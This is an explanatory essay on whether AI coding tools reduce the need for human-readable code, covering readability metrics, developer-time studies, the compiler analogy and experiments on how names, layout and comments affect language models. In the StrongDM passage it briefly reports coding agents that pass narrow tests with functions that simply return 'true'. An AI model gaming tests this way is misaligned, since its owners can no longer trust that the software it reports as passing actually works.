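# Does AI-assisted coding make hard-to-read code cheaper, and must code stay understandable to people?

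## What makes code hard to read, and what has that cost?

Source code, the text in which programmers write software, rarely stays as it was first written. Customers ask for features, faults turn up and prices change, and each time a programmer has to find the right place in the code, work out what it does and change it without breaking anything else. Programmers have therefore put effort into readability, which means how easily a person can tell what code does by reading it. Readability makes no difference to how a computer runs the program.

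Language models, which learn to predict text, now do a growing share of the work of reading, explaining and writing code. Some people conclude that the costs of unreadable code will go away. Whether they are right depends partly on what makes code hard to read and how much unreadable code has cost.

### One function in two versions

The Python function below calculates the delivery charge in an online shop. A parcel of up to 2,000 grams costs 5 euros, and a heavier one costs 9. Express delivery doubles the price, and members pay nothing for ordinary delivery.

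```python
def delivery_charge(weight_grams, is_member, is_express):
    """Return the price of delivering one parcel, in euros."""
    if weight_grams <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")

    if is_member and not is_express:
        return 0

    if weight_grams <= 2000:
        charge = 5
    else:
        charge = 9

    if is_express:
        charge = charge * 2

    return charge
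```

A programmer in a hurry, or one showing off, could write this instead:

```python
def f(a,b,c):
 if a>0:
  if c or not b:return(9,5)[a<=2000]<<c
  return 0
 raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
```

Both functions return the same price or stop with the same error for any whole-number weight and any true-or-false setting of the two options. The second is harder to read for four reasons.

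Layout is the most visible of them and matters least in the long run. The dense version has no blank lines, hardly any spaces and one-character indentation, but a formatting program can fix all of that in a moment without anyone having to understand the code.

No formatter can repair the identifiers, the names a programmer gives to variables, functions and classes. The error message lets a reader guess that `a` is a weight, but nothing in the function connects `b` with membership, so the reader has to find where `f` is used and hope for better names there.

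Control flow, the order in which the computer carries out statements and the conditions that decide between them, can also make code hard to read. The clear version finishes with each special case before moving on. The dense version puts the ordinary case inside two nested tests, places the error three lines below the condition that triggers it, and inverts the membership rule to "express, or not a member".

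The last difficulty is departure from convention, meaning the usual names, layout, structure and idioms of a language or project. The expression `(9,5)[a<=2000]` makes a pair of prices and uses the result of a comparison as a position in the pair, which works because Python treats false as 0 and true as 1. The `<<c` after it doubles the price if `c` is true, by shifting its binary digits one place to the left. Both tricks are legal Python, but hardly anyone would expect them in a price calculation. In memory experiments, experienced programmers were as slow as beginners once a snippet broke the usual conventions. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled experiments that Gopstein and colleagues ran to find the smallest patterns that reliably mislead people, which they named "atoms of confusion". One of them is using a logical operator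 in place of an if-statement, which is much like the tricks in `f`.

Working programmers give a similar list. *Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 118 practitioners in June 2024 about what they consider when they improve readability. Descriptive names drew 86% agreement, comments and documentation 84%, the complexity of functions and files 82%, structure and formatting 77%, and style standards 74%. These are opinions, and the percentages are too close to rank the causes.

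### Readability, maintainability and correctness

Readability differs from two qualities that are easily confused with it. The first is maintainability, which is how easily and safely programmers can correct, change and extend code. Suppose the shop cuts the express surcharge from double to one and a half times the normal price. In `delivery_charge`, a programmer replaces a 2 with 1.5. In `f`, the programmer must first work out that `<<c` is the surcharge, then rewrite the line, because shifting binary digits one place can only double a number. `f` is hard both to read and to maintain, but readable code can also be hard to maintain. If the shop keeps separate copies of `delivery_charge` in its website, app and invoicing system, each copy is readable, but every price change takes three edits, and sooner or later someone will forget one.

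Code is correct if it does what its owners want. The two versions do the same thing, so they are either both correct or both wrong. If the shop had meant to give members free delivery only on light parcels, both would contain the same mistake, but a person reading the first version would be more likely to notice it.

Shortcuts in code that make later changes more expensive are usually called technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in 1992. *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) quotes his original wording: "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." He thought a little debt speeds up development as long as the team soon rewrites the code. The term covers much more than hard-to-read code, including missing tests, a poor division of the system into parts and out-of-date documentation,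 which matters when interpreting the cost figures below.

### Putting a number on it

Cyclomatic complexity, a measure from the 1970s that analysis tools still use, counts the decisions in a piece of code. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a better rule than the common one of limiting a routine by its length. Fifty lines that consist of 25 if-statements in a row, he pointed out, can have 33.5 million different paths through them, and nobody will test more than a few. So he proposed to draw each routine as a graph, in which every node is a block of code that runs straight through and every edge is a possible jump from one block to another. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity of a single routine is

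*v* = *e* − *n* + 2.

A simple if-else has four edges and four nodes, which gives a cyclomatic complexity of 2. McCabe also proved that you can get the same number without drawing the graph, by counting the conditions and adding one. Each part of a compound condition counts separately.

The clear function has five conditions, so its complexity is 6. One condition tests for a positive weight, two form the membership rule (`is_member` and `not is_express`), one compares the weight with 2,000 grams, and one tests for express delivery. The dense function has only three conditions (`a>0`, `c` and `not b`), so its complexity is 4.

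By this measure, the unreadable version is simpler. The count does not include names, spacing or comments, and it misses the decisions that the two tricks turned into arithmetic. McCabe wanted to measure testability at least as much as clarity, and he noted that the number depends only on a program's decision structure. The low score is misleading even for testing, because a careful tester would still check both the 5-euro and the 9-euro price. The measure works better on ordinary code whose programmers are not trying to lower the score. McCabe received 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics project, several of them with complexities between 16 and 64, and later learned that the project members had picked them because they were troublesome. The ranking by complexity closely matched the members' ranking by reliability. He suggested an upper limit of 10 per routine, which he called "reasonable,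 but not magical".

CodeHealth, a score that the Swedish company CodeScene sells as part of its analysis tools, uses cyclomatic complexity as one ingredient among many. CodeScene's *Code Health*, the product documentation, puts the number of factors at more than 25. The program scans each file for known faults, among them:

- deep nesting, where if-statements sit inside other if-statements or loops
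- duplicated logic that programmers keep having to change in several places at once
- the "bumpy road", a function with several separate lumps of nested logic that belong in functions of their own
- the "brain method", a central function that is also long, heavily branched and deeply nested

Borg and colleagues explain that the tool combines the number and severity of these faults into a score for each file from 1 to 10. A file that scores 9 or more is considered healthy, one from 4 up to 9 is in the warning band, and one below 4 is on alert. For a whole codebase, CodeScene averages the file scores, weighted by lines of code. A codebase with a 5,000-line file that scores 2 and two tiny files that score 10 therefore gets about 2.2, whereas a plain average would give a misleadingly high 7.3.

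CodeHealth's exact formula is proprietary. Customers can reduce the weight of a rule or switch it off, which may raise a score without any change to the code. Two of the listed factors concern people more than text: many developers working in the same file, and complex code whose author has left the organisation. CodeScene's published examples include neither poor names nor cramped layout, which are most of what makes `f` obscure. CodeHealth mainly measures structure, which matters because much of the research on cost relies on it, including the newer work on whether the score predicts how well AI tools perform.

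### What it has cost developers

Developers have to spend time working out what code does. In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza tried to measure this time from recorded activity. They logged every keystroke, mouse movement and window change in the programming environments of 18 developers who worked in Pharo, a variety of the Smalltalk language, over 738 sessions totalling almost 200 hours. Understanding took about 70% of the time and editing about 5%. Most of the rest went on rearranging windows and on other programs.

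The 70% is an inference, because understanding can't be logged directly. Minelli and colleagues assumed that a developer who pauses for more than a second between bursts of typing or mouse movement is thinking about the program. They added the time developers spent inspecting running objects or moving the mouse over the text. A developer who pauses may well be thinking about existing code, but may also be planning new code or looking at a phone. The researchers acknowledge that phone use could make the estimate too high, but they say developers probably spent some of their time outside the programming environment reading documentation, which would tend to make it too low. More than half of the sessions came from a single developer, whose figure was 75%. The others ranged from about 40% to 94%, although the extremes come from people with few recordings.

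Other, less precise evidence supports this. Xia, Bao and colleagues applied the same activity categories to a record that also covered applications outside the programming environment. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) cites an average of about 60% from later research. In the survey by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 65% of practitioners said they spent more than half of their working time reading. It seems safe to say that understanding code takes far more time than typing it. These figures don't show how much of that time clearer code would save, since even excellent code takes time to understand.

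Besker and colleagues came closer to that by surveying 43 developers at six companies twice a week for seven weeks in the autumn of 2016. Each survey asked what share of their working time they had wasted because of technical debt since the previous one. The 473 reports averaged 23.1%. The median was lower, at 17.1%, because a minority reported very heavy losses. Six developers put theirs at more than half of their time, while the most common answer was between zero and 10%. Losses varied a good deal by company and type of software, but little by years of experience. When the researchers repeated the study with 47 developers at a German company, this time asking about the main task of each week, the average was 28.5%.

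All of these data are self-reported, and the participants had just received teaching material on what technical debt is. Still, reports that cover three days at a time are probably better than a single guess about a whole career. When some of the same researchers had earlier asked 258 practitioners for one overall estimate, the answer was 36%. The larger problem for this question is that the developers counted poor tests, poor architecture and missing documents as technical debt, along with poor code. Reported waste was higher when developers had to do extra analysis of source code, the activity closest to struggling with an unreadable file. The difference was about 12 percentage points in the first study and 10 in the second. In about a quarter of their reports, developers also said that existing debt had forced them to add more, at least to a small extent.

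Tornhill and Borg used records from Jira, a program in which teams track their tasks and defects, instead of self-reports. They compared these records with the CodeHealth of 30,737 files in 14 programming languages, taken from 39 commercial codebases whose owners use CodeScene. For each file, they measured the time from when a developer marked a task as in progress to the last saved change that refers to the task. This is elapsed time rather than hours spent working. The cut-off for healthy code was 8 at that time and was later raised to 9.

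| CodeHealth of the file | Files | Defects per file | Average development time per task | Longest task, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (8 or more) | 27,352 | 0.25 | 130 hours | 252 hours |
| Warning (4 to 8) | 3,035 | 0.94 | 232 hours | 567 hours |
| Alert (below 4) | 350 | 3.70 | 292 hours | 2,166 hours |

Files on alert had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and tasks in them took 124% longer. Tasks in files in the warning band took 78% longer. The longest tasks in files on alert took almost nine times as long as the longest tasks in healthy files (last column), which is perhaps the most useful comparison for anyone who has to promise a delivery date.

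The factor of 15 may partly reflect file size, because it compares defects per file, not per line. CodeScene gives large files lower scores, and more code has more room for mistakes. Tornhill and Borg found that development time correlated only weakly with the number of lines added (0.13, against −0.58 for CodeHealth), but they report no such check for defects. The alert group is also small, at about 1% of the files, and when one saved change touched several files, the method gave each of them the same time. Tornhill and Borg concede that repeated bug fixes may have left files in a bad state, rather than the other way around, and that CodeScene's customers may not be typical. Tornhill worked for CodeScene, which has an interest in the result. The 124% delay seems more reliable than the defect ratio, but it is also a correlation.

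None of these studies isolates readability in the narrow sense. Politowski and colleagues, whom Tornhill and Borg cite, provide a more direct figure. They found that code with the "spaghetti" pattern, a tangle of control flow, took 39.5% more time to understand than code without it.

### How a language model reads code

Those hours are all human time, but a language model receives code in another form. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be a whole word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces, and replaces each with a number. The name `delivery_charge` might become two or three tokens and `f` only one, depending on the model. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, given all those before it, adds one to the sequence and repeats. Models are usually priced by the token, so the dense function is the cheaper of the two to process once.

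A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls this limit the context window, and it includes both input and output tokens.

A coding agent is a language model that searches files, edits them and runs commands over many steps to finish a task. *How Claude Code works* describes the cycle for Anthropic's agent as gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. In the express surcharge example, suppose a programmer has already updated the tests. The agent runs them and gets an error message showing that a 3-kilogram express parcel costs 18 euros instead of the expected 13.50. It searches the project for words such as "express" or "delivery", opens the matching files, edits the line that doubles the charge and reruns the tests, repeating the cycle if they fail. The search finds `delivery_charge` directly, whereas the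 agent would have to find `f` through the test or other code that uses the function.

Every file the agent opens and every error message it receives goes into the context window, along with the user's instructions and the conversation so far. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. Quality can suffer even before then, because the model's performance degrades as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Best practices*. Reading therefore uses limited resources when an agent does it too, though not the ones that Minelli or Besker measured. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change of units. Three decades of research on technical debt counted people's attention and working time,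 whereas an agent's reading is billed in tokens.

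## Why do some argue that readable code is no longer needed?

If an agent finds the delivery function, changes the surcharge and reruns the tests, the programmer who asked for the change may never open the file. Clear names and tidy structure then seem to serve readers who have stopped turning up. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Readable code is worth its price because people have to understand code before they can change it.
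2. Language models can now do the understanding, and make the change too.
3. People can call a model back whenever the code needs changing again.
4. Effort spent on making code readable is therefore wasted.

The first three steps are empirical. The studies of developers' time partly support the first, since they show that understanding code takes far longer than typing it. Researchers can test whether a model works as well with the name `f` as with `delivery_charge`, though the answer may well depend on the model. They can also test whether a model can work on an old system that it has no record of building.

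The conclusion depends on two more assumptions. The first is that people read code only to change it, but whoever is responsible for a running system may want to read its code even when they don't plan to change it. The second is that a model uses about as many tokens to read bad code as good code. If bad code takes more tokens, readability still saves money.

### Nir Shavit's farewell

Nir Shavit, who teaches computer science at MIT, makes a bold version of the case in *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), an essay that MIT's computing laboratory CSAIL posted in October. He compares today's coding tools to engines bolted onto horse-drawn carriages. The tools are very fast, but they produce the kind of code that people write because they learned from such code. A programmer still has to check that the code does what's needed.

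Shavit doesn't expect this to last. Chess and Go programs began by imitating human play, then trained by playing millions of games against themselves and found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Similarly, he thinks that once coding models train to optimise as well as to imitate, they will drop human habits of clarity and find constructs that "work well and read terribly".

Programs would then become what Shavit calls "algorithmic objects". People could observe and test their behaviour, as they can with a physical object, but would largely be unable to understand their inner workings. For the delivery charge, they would enter weights and settings and check the resulting prices. They could still look inside at great expense, much as physicists probe nature, though Shavit isn't sure how much they would learn. He therefore expects computer science to move closer to the natural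 sciences.

If nobody can inspect a program, people need another basis for trusting it, and Shavit proposes AI tools that they have come to trust. He compares this to farmers who carefully balance a pig against a pile of rocks and then guess what a rock weighs. In his view, software teams already rely on a similar guess. They give a programmer a task, trust that person to write and test the code, and add the result to their system based on an estimate of the programmer's skill. An AI "programmer" has the added advantage of always being available to analyse or modify the code. Shavit argues that comments and readability for human maintainers would no longer be worth the effort, and that software could become more complex with effectively no limit. Returning to the carriages, he calls human-readable code "horseshit, a by-product of an old technology's way of doing things". He wants universities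 to teach students how to use code objects that nobody ever needs to read.

The essay is a forecast and contains no measurements. Its comparison with chess is shaky because a chess program gets an exact result at the end of every game, and software has no equivalent. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Justin McCarthy, the chief technology officer of the software company StrongDM, had a team that let agents write all of its code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) recalls that the agents soon found that a function that simply returns "true" will pass a narrow test. The comparison also overlooks maintenance, which code needs and a chess move does not. Later models will have to edit the code that today's models write, so developers may have a reason to train today's models to keep their code in order.

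The idea of calling the programmer back is stronger. CodeHealth counts it against a file if the author of complex code has left the organisation, whereas a model can still be called on later. But the model doesn't remember writing the code unless someone has kept a record and puts it in the context window. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A developer ran Vendetect, the security firm's tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. He asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself, because deep recursion can crash a Python program. Claude's rewrite of the function stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The recursion had never gone more than a few levels deep. The crash was actually caused by two files whose names differed only in upper and lower case, which the developer's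 Mac couldn't tell apart.

This is a single case from 2025, and the project's existing tests caught the mistake. Still, a comment could have recorded the missing fact. When a model reads `delivery_charge` next year, the code will show that members pay the full price for express delivery, but not whether the shop intended that. Even if Shavit is right that comments for human maintainers will disappear, models may need some of the same information.

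### Who has stopped reading?

McCarthy's team has turned the argument into a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The agents work from specifications, and the team judges the software by trying it on scenarios, often kept outside the codebase so that agents can't adjust the code or the tests to fit them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, describes a visit to the team in October 2025, when it had three members. They were building software to manage user permissions across several services, and Willison remarked that security software is the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code.

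McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month and finds the approach much less interesting at that price. The team saves the time it would have spent reading code but pays for a lot of automatic checking, so its example doesn't show that giving up readability saves money overall. The example also leaves open who is responsible for software that nobody reviewed. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes existing regulation as unprepared for that question.

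Milder forms of the practice are common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisation relies on agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the respondents may not be typical, but the results suggest that many organisations have cut back on reading code without being sure they understand what they run.

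Addy Osmani, who helps build a coding tool and admits that he isn't neutral, makes a more cautious forecast than Shavit's. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) expects people in each industry to stop reading most code line by line as soon as they have other grounds for trusting what they run. A person would still decide what to release. This forecast seems easier to defend because it leaves room for a team to keep reading code wherever its other checks are poor.

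### Mark Seemann's thought experiment

Shavit says little about how unreadable code would hold up over years of changes. Mark Seemann, a programmer whose book *Code That Fits in Your Head* is about writing code within the limits of human understanding, took up that problem in July 2026. He asked whether code quality would still matter in a future where people neither write nor read code. By quality he meant a codebase's structure, readability and ease of change, not how well the software works for its users.

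Seemann thinks programmers follow rules such as keeping functions short, choosing descriptive names and limiting cyclomatic complexity because people can keep only so much in mind. If no people were involved, those rules might no longer apply. Programming languages are also built mostly for people, so models might end up with one of their own, and some programmers are already experimenting with such languages. Seemann imagines one called LLaMe. It might not have functions, in which case advice about keeping them short would be meaningless.

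Seemann uses duplicated code as an example. Duplication, as in the shop with three copies of `delivery_charge`, causes trouble because people can't search a whole codebase in their heads. If a model could reliably find every copy and make the same change to each, the duplication might do no harm. Seemann says he knows of many reasons this could be harder than it sounds. One difficulty is that the copies become different over time. If the app's version has gained a holiday discount, the model has to work out whether the difference is deliberate before treating the copies alike.

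He also thinks technical debt could conceivably build up in LLaMe. Even machine code, the numeric instructions a processor carries out, involves choices, such as whether to reuse a register (one of the processor's small storage slots) or use a second one. Some ways of structuring a LLaMe program would probably make it harder to change and take more tokens to work with. Nobody would know which, because all the books and talks on code quality deal with human problems. Models would have to learn from their own experience, and might do so quickly if each generation trained on what the previous one had learned.

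If they didn't, the owners would be stuck with software that kept getting slower and more expensive to change, for reasons no person could diagnose. Seemann doesn't predict this. He says he doesn't know, and calls some of his thoughts on the subject "mostly idle speculation". But if debt can build up in LLaMe, it doesn't follow that effort on code quality is wasted. A person or a model would still have to put in that effort, for a different kind of reader.

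If programming languages served only to make code readable, models might as well write machine code. In an earlier article, *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, Seemann (2026) gives several reasons against this, which hold even when nobody reads the code. Machine code for one kind of processor won't run on another, whereas a compiler can translate the same C program for many. Some languages also rule out whole classes of mistakes before a program runs, for instance by refusing to compile code that might use a missing value. Seemann wouldn't trust a model to write internet-facing software even in C, which makes memory errors easy.

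### The comparison with compilers

Hardly anyone now reads the machine code that a compiler produces from a program written in a language such as C or Rust. Supporters of unread code think programmers will soon stop reading source code too. *LLMs are compilers* describes a model as a compiler from English to a high-level language, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in January 2023, "The hottest new programming language is English". One reader of Shavit's essay, who had started out around 1980 writing assembly, the human-readable notation for machine code, also saw AI as just one more level of abstraction.

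The analogy works only if people can trust a model for the reasons they trust a compiler. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved about 90% of its algorithms correct with proof-checking software. CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains what their theorem guarantees. If the compiler translates any program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one of the source program's possible observable behaviours. Observable behaviour includes whether the program finishes and what it reads and writes, but not how fast it runs or how much memory it uses. A program can have several possible behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

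Most compilers come without such a proof. Yang and colleagues, whom the CompCert developers quote, spent two and a half years testing C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code for some valid program, although six years of processor time turned up no such error in the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. Compiler bugs hardly matter for everyday software, because the source code has far more bugs than the compiler adds. But when lives are at stake, teams may still review the assembly code the compiler produces.

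The usual objection to the compiler analogy is that models, unlike compilers, are unpredictable. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, writes in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs each time, but he can't count on a stored prompt to give the same result. *I still care about the code* (2025) calls models "inferrers" rather than compilers for much the same reason.

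Randomness is probably the wrong thing to worry about, though. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* gives the example of a compiler that picks registers at random. It would produce different machine code every time, but nobody would mind, because the program would still do what its source code specifies. Switching off most of a model's randomness also doesn't make its code more trustworthy. Programming languages, unlike prompts, have semantics, which are rules that fix what each program means. Java's rules fill 892 pages, and if a program's behavior doesn't match them, there is a bug in the Java tools that someone can fix.

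Suppose the shop's owner asks a model for a function in which "members get free delivery". The request leaves open whether that includes express delivery or heavy parcels. Even a model that never makes a mistake would have to pick an answer, and the owner might not notice which one it picked. A compiler that receives `delivery_charge` doesn't have to make that choice. StrongDM has released a coding agent as three files of specifications with no code, for users to feed to their own agents. Willison describes the specifications as very detailed, but two users will probably still get programs that differ in places.

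Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python. All three wrote the same obvious code, which gives a different result when the number is too large for C. This is rather weak evidence against the models, because C leaves the result undefined in that case and allows a compiler to do anything. The Python matches the C wherever C has a definite answer. The more serious problem is that the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler did, and the C code contains no record of that.

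Compilers are also easier to repair than language models. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that when a user reports a compiler bug, its developers can find the faulty code, fix it and add a test so that the bug doesn't return. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. And because companies run compilers so often, *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) puts the acceptable rate of bad output at well under one in a billion.

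Source code is therefore more important to the analogy than its supporters allow. Programmers could stop reading machine code because they still had a precise text one level up. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that programming needs a "repository of determinism", a role C or Python now fills. If people stop reading source code too and keep only an English prompt, they have no precise text left.

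### Putting the model inside a compiler

*But LLMs are not deterministic!* offers a reasonable defence of the analogy. It argues that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that programmers can do the same here with detailed specifications, tests and feedback. Fowler suggests in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that software engineers may now have to allow for things they can't measure, as structural engineers always have. This approach deals with randomness and many ordinary mistakes, but not with vague requests. For example, tests can't settle whether members should pay for express delivery if nobody has decided.

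A better answer is to give the model a request that has only one correct result. Henniger, Chong and Amin's *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language built on this principle, in which the programmer writes only constraints on the result. To get the largest number in a list, for example, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger, but not how to find it. An ordinary translation program turns the constraints into statements to prove, and a language model writes both the code and the proofs. Verification software then checks the code and proofs, and returns them to the model with the errors if they fail.

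One of those proofs makes the approach resemble a compiler. Write *pre*(*x*) for the conditions on the input *x*, and *q*(*x*, *o*) for the statement that output *o* satisfies all the constraints for that input. The model has to prove that, for all *x*, *o*₁ and *o*₂,

*pre*(*x*) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₁) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₂) ⇒ *o*₁ = *o*₂.

In other words, any two outputs that satisfy the constraints must be the same. If the shop's owner specified only that members pay nothing for ordinary delivery, an express parcel could cost 5 euros or 500. It would be impossible to prove that only one output is allowed, and the owner would have to specify the express price before getting any code. A further proof has to show that at least one output satisfies the constraints, which rules out contradictions. Once the proofs succeed, the constraints alone determine what the program outputs, so people almost never need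 to read its code and can have a model regenerate it at any time.

Henniger and colleagues tried Djinnlang on several examples, and a model rebuilt the language's own translation program from its specification. They call it a proof of concept, and it is far from a commercial codebase. The proofs don't cover speed, so a model could still write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs, and a bug in the verification software could let bad code through. A proof also can't show that the constraints match what the owner wants. If the shop meant to give members free delivery only on light parcels but the constraints omit the weight limit, the verified program will deliver heavy ones free too.

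People therefore still have to read the constraints. Henniger and colleagues made the constraints look like an ordinary indented program so that readers without training in logic can skim them. They concede that this layout can mislead readers, because the lines appear to run one after another when they all hold at once.

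## Which kinds of hard-to-read code confuse a language model?

People can stop reading code only if models can read it for them, including code as dense as `f`. Researchers test this by changing the text of a short program without changing its behaviour, running both versions to confirm that they do the same thing, and asking a model the same question about each. If the model does worse on the altered version, the change in the text caused the drop.

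How much hard-to-read code confuses a model depends partly on what the model is asked to do. It can work out a program's output for a given input from the code alone, whatever the names and layout, but to describe what the program is for, it may need information that only the names contain. Other experiments ask the model to fill a gap in a program, then run tests on the result.

### Layout

Layout makes the least difference. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, gave ten models about 1,300 short programs in C++, C#, Java and Python, each with its middle missing. They presented every program twice, once in a standard layout and once without the spaces, line breaks and indentation that the language doesn't require. Removing this formatting cut input tokens by an average of 24.5% and barely changed accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, filled the gap correctly in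 79.1% of the formatted programs and 80.0% of the unformatted ones.

The savings depend on the programming language. Java programs shrank by 34.9% but Python programs by only 6.5%, because Python uses line breaks and indentation to mark where blocks of code begin and end. Claude 3.7's average reduction of 23% would have saved 69 cents per million input tokens, which cost $3 at the time.

A few models scored lower without formatting, though none of the drops was statistically significant. Phi-3.5, a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had the largest drop, from 16.9% to 12.7% in C++. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-2.5 each lost about three points in Python. Some scores rose, including GPT-4o's in Python, which went from 66.4% to 71.5%. Gemini 1.5 handled fully formatted and fully unformatted code about equally well, but lost three or four points when the researchers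 removed only the spaces, only the indentation or only the line breaks. Pan and colleagues suspect that half-formatted code is rare in training data. If so, Gemini's scores fell more because the code was unfamiliar than because it was untidy.

This test was fairly easy because each program came with a detailed description of the problem, so a model could write much of the missing part without using the surrounding code. The models date from early 2025 or before, though newer ones are unlikely to have more trouble with layout.

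Getting models to write unformatted code is harder. They formatted their output as usual even when the input was unformatted, so the output shrank by only about 2.5%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to omit formatting, its output shrank by 27% on average, but its accuracy in Python fell from 71.5% to 59.7%. Given the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the language requires, writing `staticbool` for `static bool`, and its accuracy in C# fell from 76.4% to 4.4%.

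Compressed indentation can also confuse a coding agent. In *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026), an agent that read files with compressed indentation made invalid edits because their indentation didn't match the original files. The researchers fixed this by telling it always to indent by four spaces. It's probably better to keep the files formatted for people and save tokens by converting them on the way to the model and back. Pan and colleagues built a converter that takes 76 milliseconds per program.

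### Names

Models depend much more on names. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed a test called Face/Off, which changes the names in a program and nothing else. The new names can be similar (near-synonyms, so `count_words` might become `tally_terms`), empty (placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`) or misleading (taken from an unrelated program, so `count_words` might become `send_email`). The table shows how one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, did on four tasks.

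| Task for GPT-4o-mini | Original names | Similar | Empty | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this description fit the code? | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |
| Which of two descriptions fits? | 99.0% | not tested | 99.0% | 76.1% |
| Complete the function | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| What type of value does this variable hold? | 82.6% | not tested | 79.5% | 84.9% |

Misleading names lead a model to a particular wrong answer. In the second task, the wrong description belonged to the program that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o-mini chose as well with meaningless names as with the originals, but with misleading ones it picked the wrong description almost a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 did little better than a coin toss, at 52.4%. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`,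 the model wrote code that counted odd and even numbers, although the lines it had already seen calculated an average.

Oddly, near-synonyms did more harm than placeholder names in code completion. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did slightly better with placeholders (89.4%) than with the original names (86.2%). Shen and colleagues think near-synonyms may bring wrong associations that placeholders don't, but they didn't test this.

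As a check, the last task used 317 variables whose type a reader can work out from the surrounding code. The researchers renamed only those variables, and none of the three models they tried did significantly worse than with the original names. Models therefore seem to rely on a name mainly when the surrounding code doesn't make the answer clear.

Names also affect how well a model finds code. When OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 had to find the program that matched a description, its score fell from 91.5 to 72.2 with empty names and to 47.2 with misleading ones. A model would score 100 if it always ranked the right program first, and 50 if it always ranked it second.

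Summaries also got worse, and some seem to have depended little on the code's logic. The researchers scored each one-sentence summary by how much its wording overlapped with a human description. GPT-3.5 scored 18.8 on the original programs and 15.0 on programs with empty names. It also scored 15.0 when the researchers shuffled all the tokens of the original programs, which destroyed the logic but kept the vocabulary.

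Warning the models that the names might be wrong, or telling them to replace the names before answering, recovered only part of the loss. However, the models are old, and the newest general-purpose ones date from 2024.

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in larger models. They asked four models to summarise Python classes (a class bundles related functions and data) and had GPT-4o mark the summaries out of 100. When they replaced the names in the code with uninformative ones, the marks fell from 87.3 to 58.7 for GPT-4o, from 86.2 to 66.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 87.2 to 72.1 for Qwen3-Coder and from 87.7 to 76.7 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when the code had its original names. Without them, the model described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned a game.

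On solutions to programming contests, GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Half of the variable names in those programs are already no longer than about two characters, and a well-known algorithm is recognisable from its structure. Business code usually isn't recognisable that way, and no model, however capable, can tell from `f` alone that one of the settings stands for membership.

Le, Pham and colleagues also found losses in predicting output, even though that task shouldn't require names. On 37 of the more complicated classes, DeepSeek V3's score fell from 90.0% to 88.8% with misleading names, to 85.5% with placeholders, and to 69.3% with names made of nearly identical characters. People would also struggle with the lookalike names, because the variables would be hard to tell apart.

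Some of these losses may occur because the model is less able to recall memorized answers. When the researchers changed the inputs of well-known contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer to the old input nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. The familiar names apparently helped it recall a published answer. A model can't do this with a company's private code, so experiments on public programs may overstate how much names help a model to reason.

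Comments can mislead a model in the same way as names. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models from 2024 and early 2025 predict a program's output without reasoning step by step. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, while adding false comments lowered it by 13.5, although comments have no effect on what a program does. This suggests that a wrong comment can be worse than none, though the false comments in the test were denser and more blatant than the out-of-date ones in real projects.

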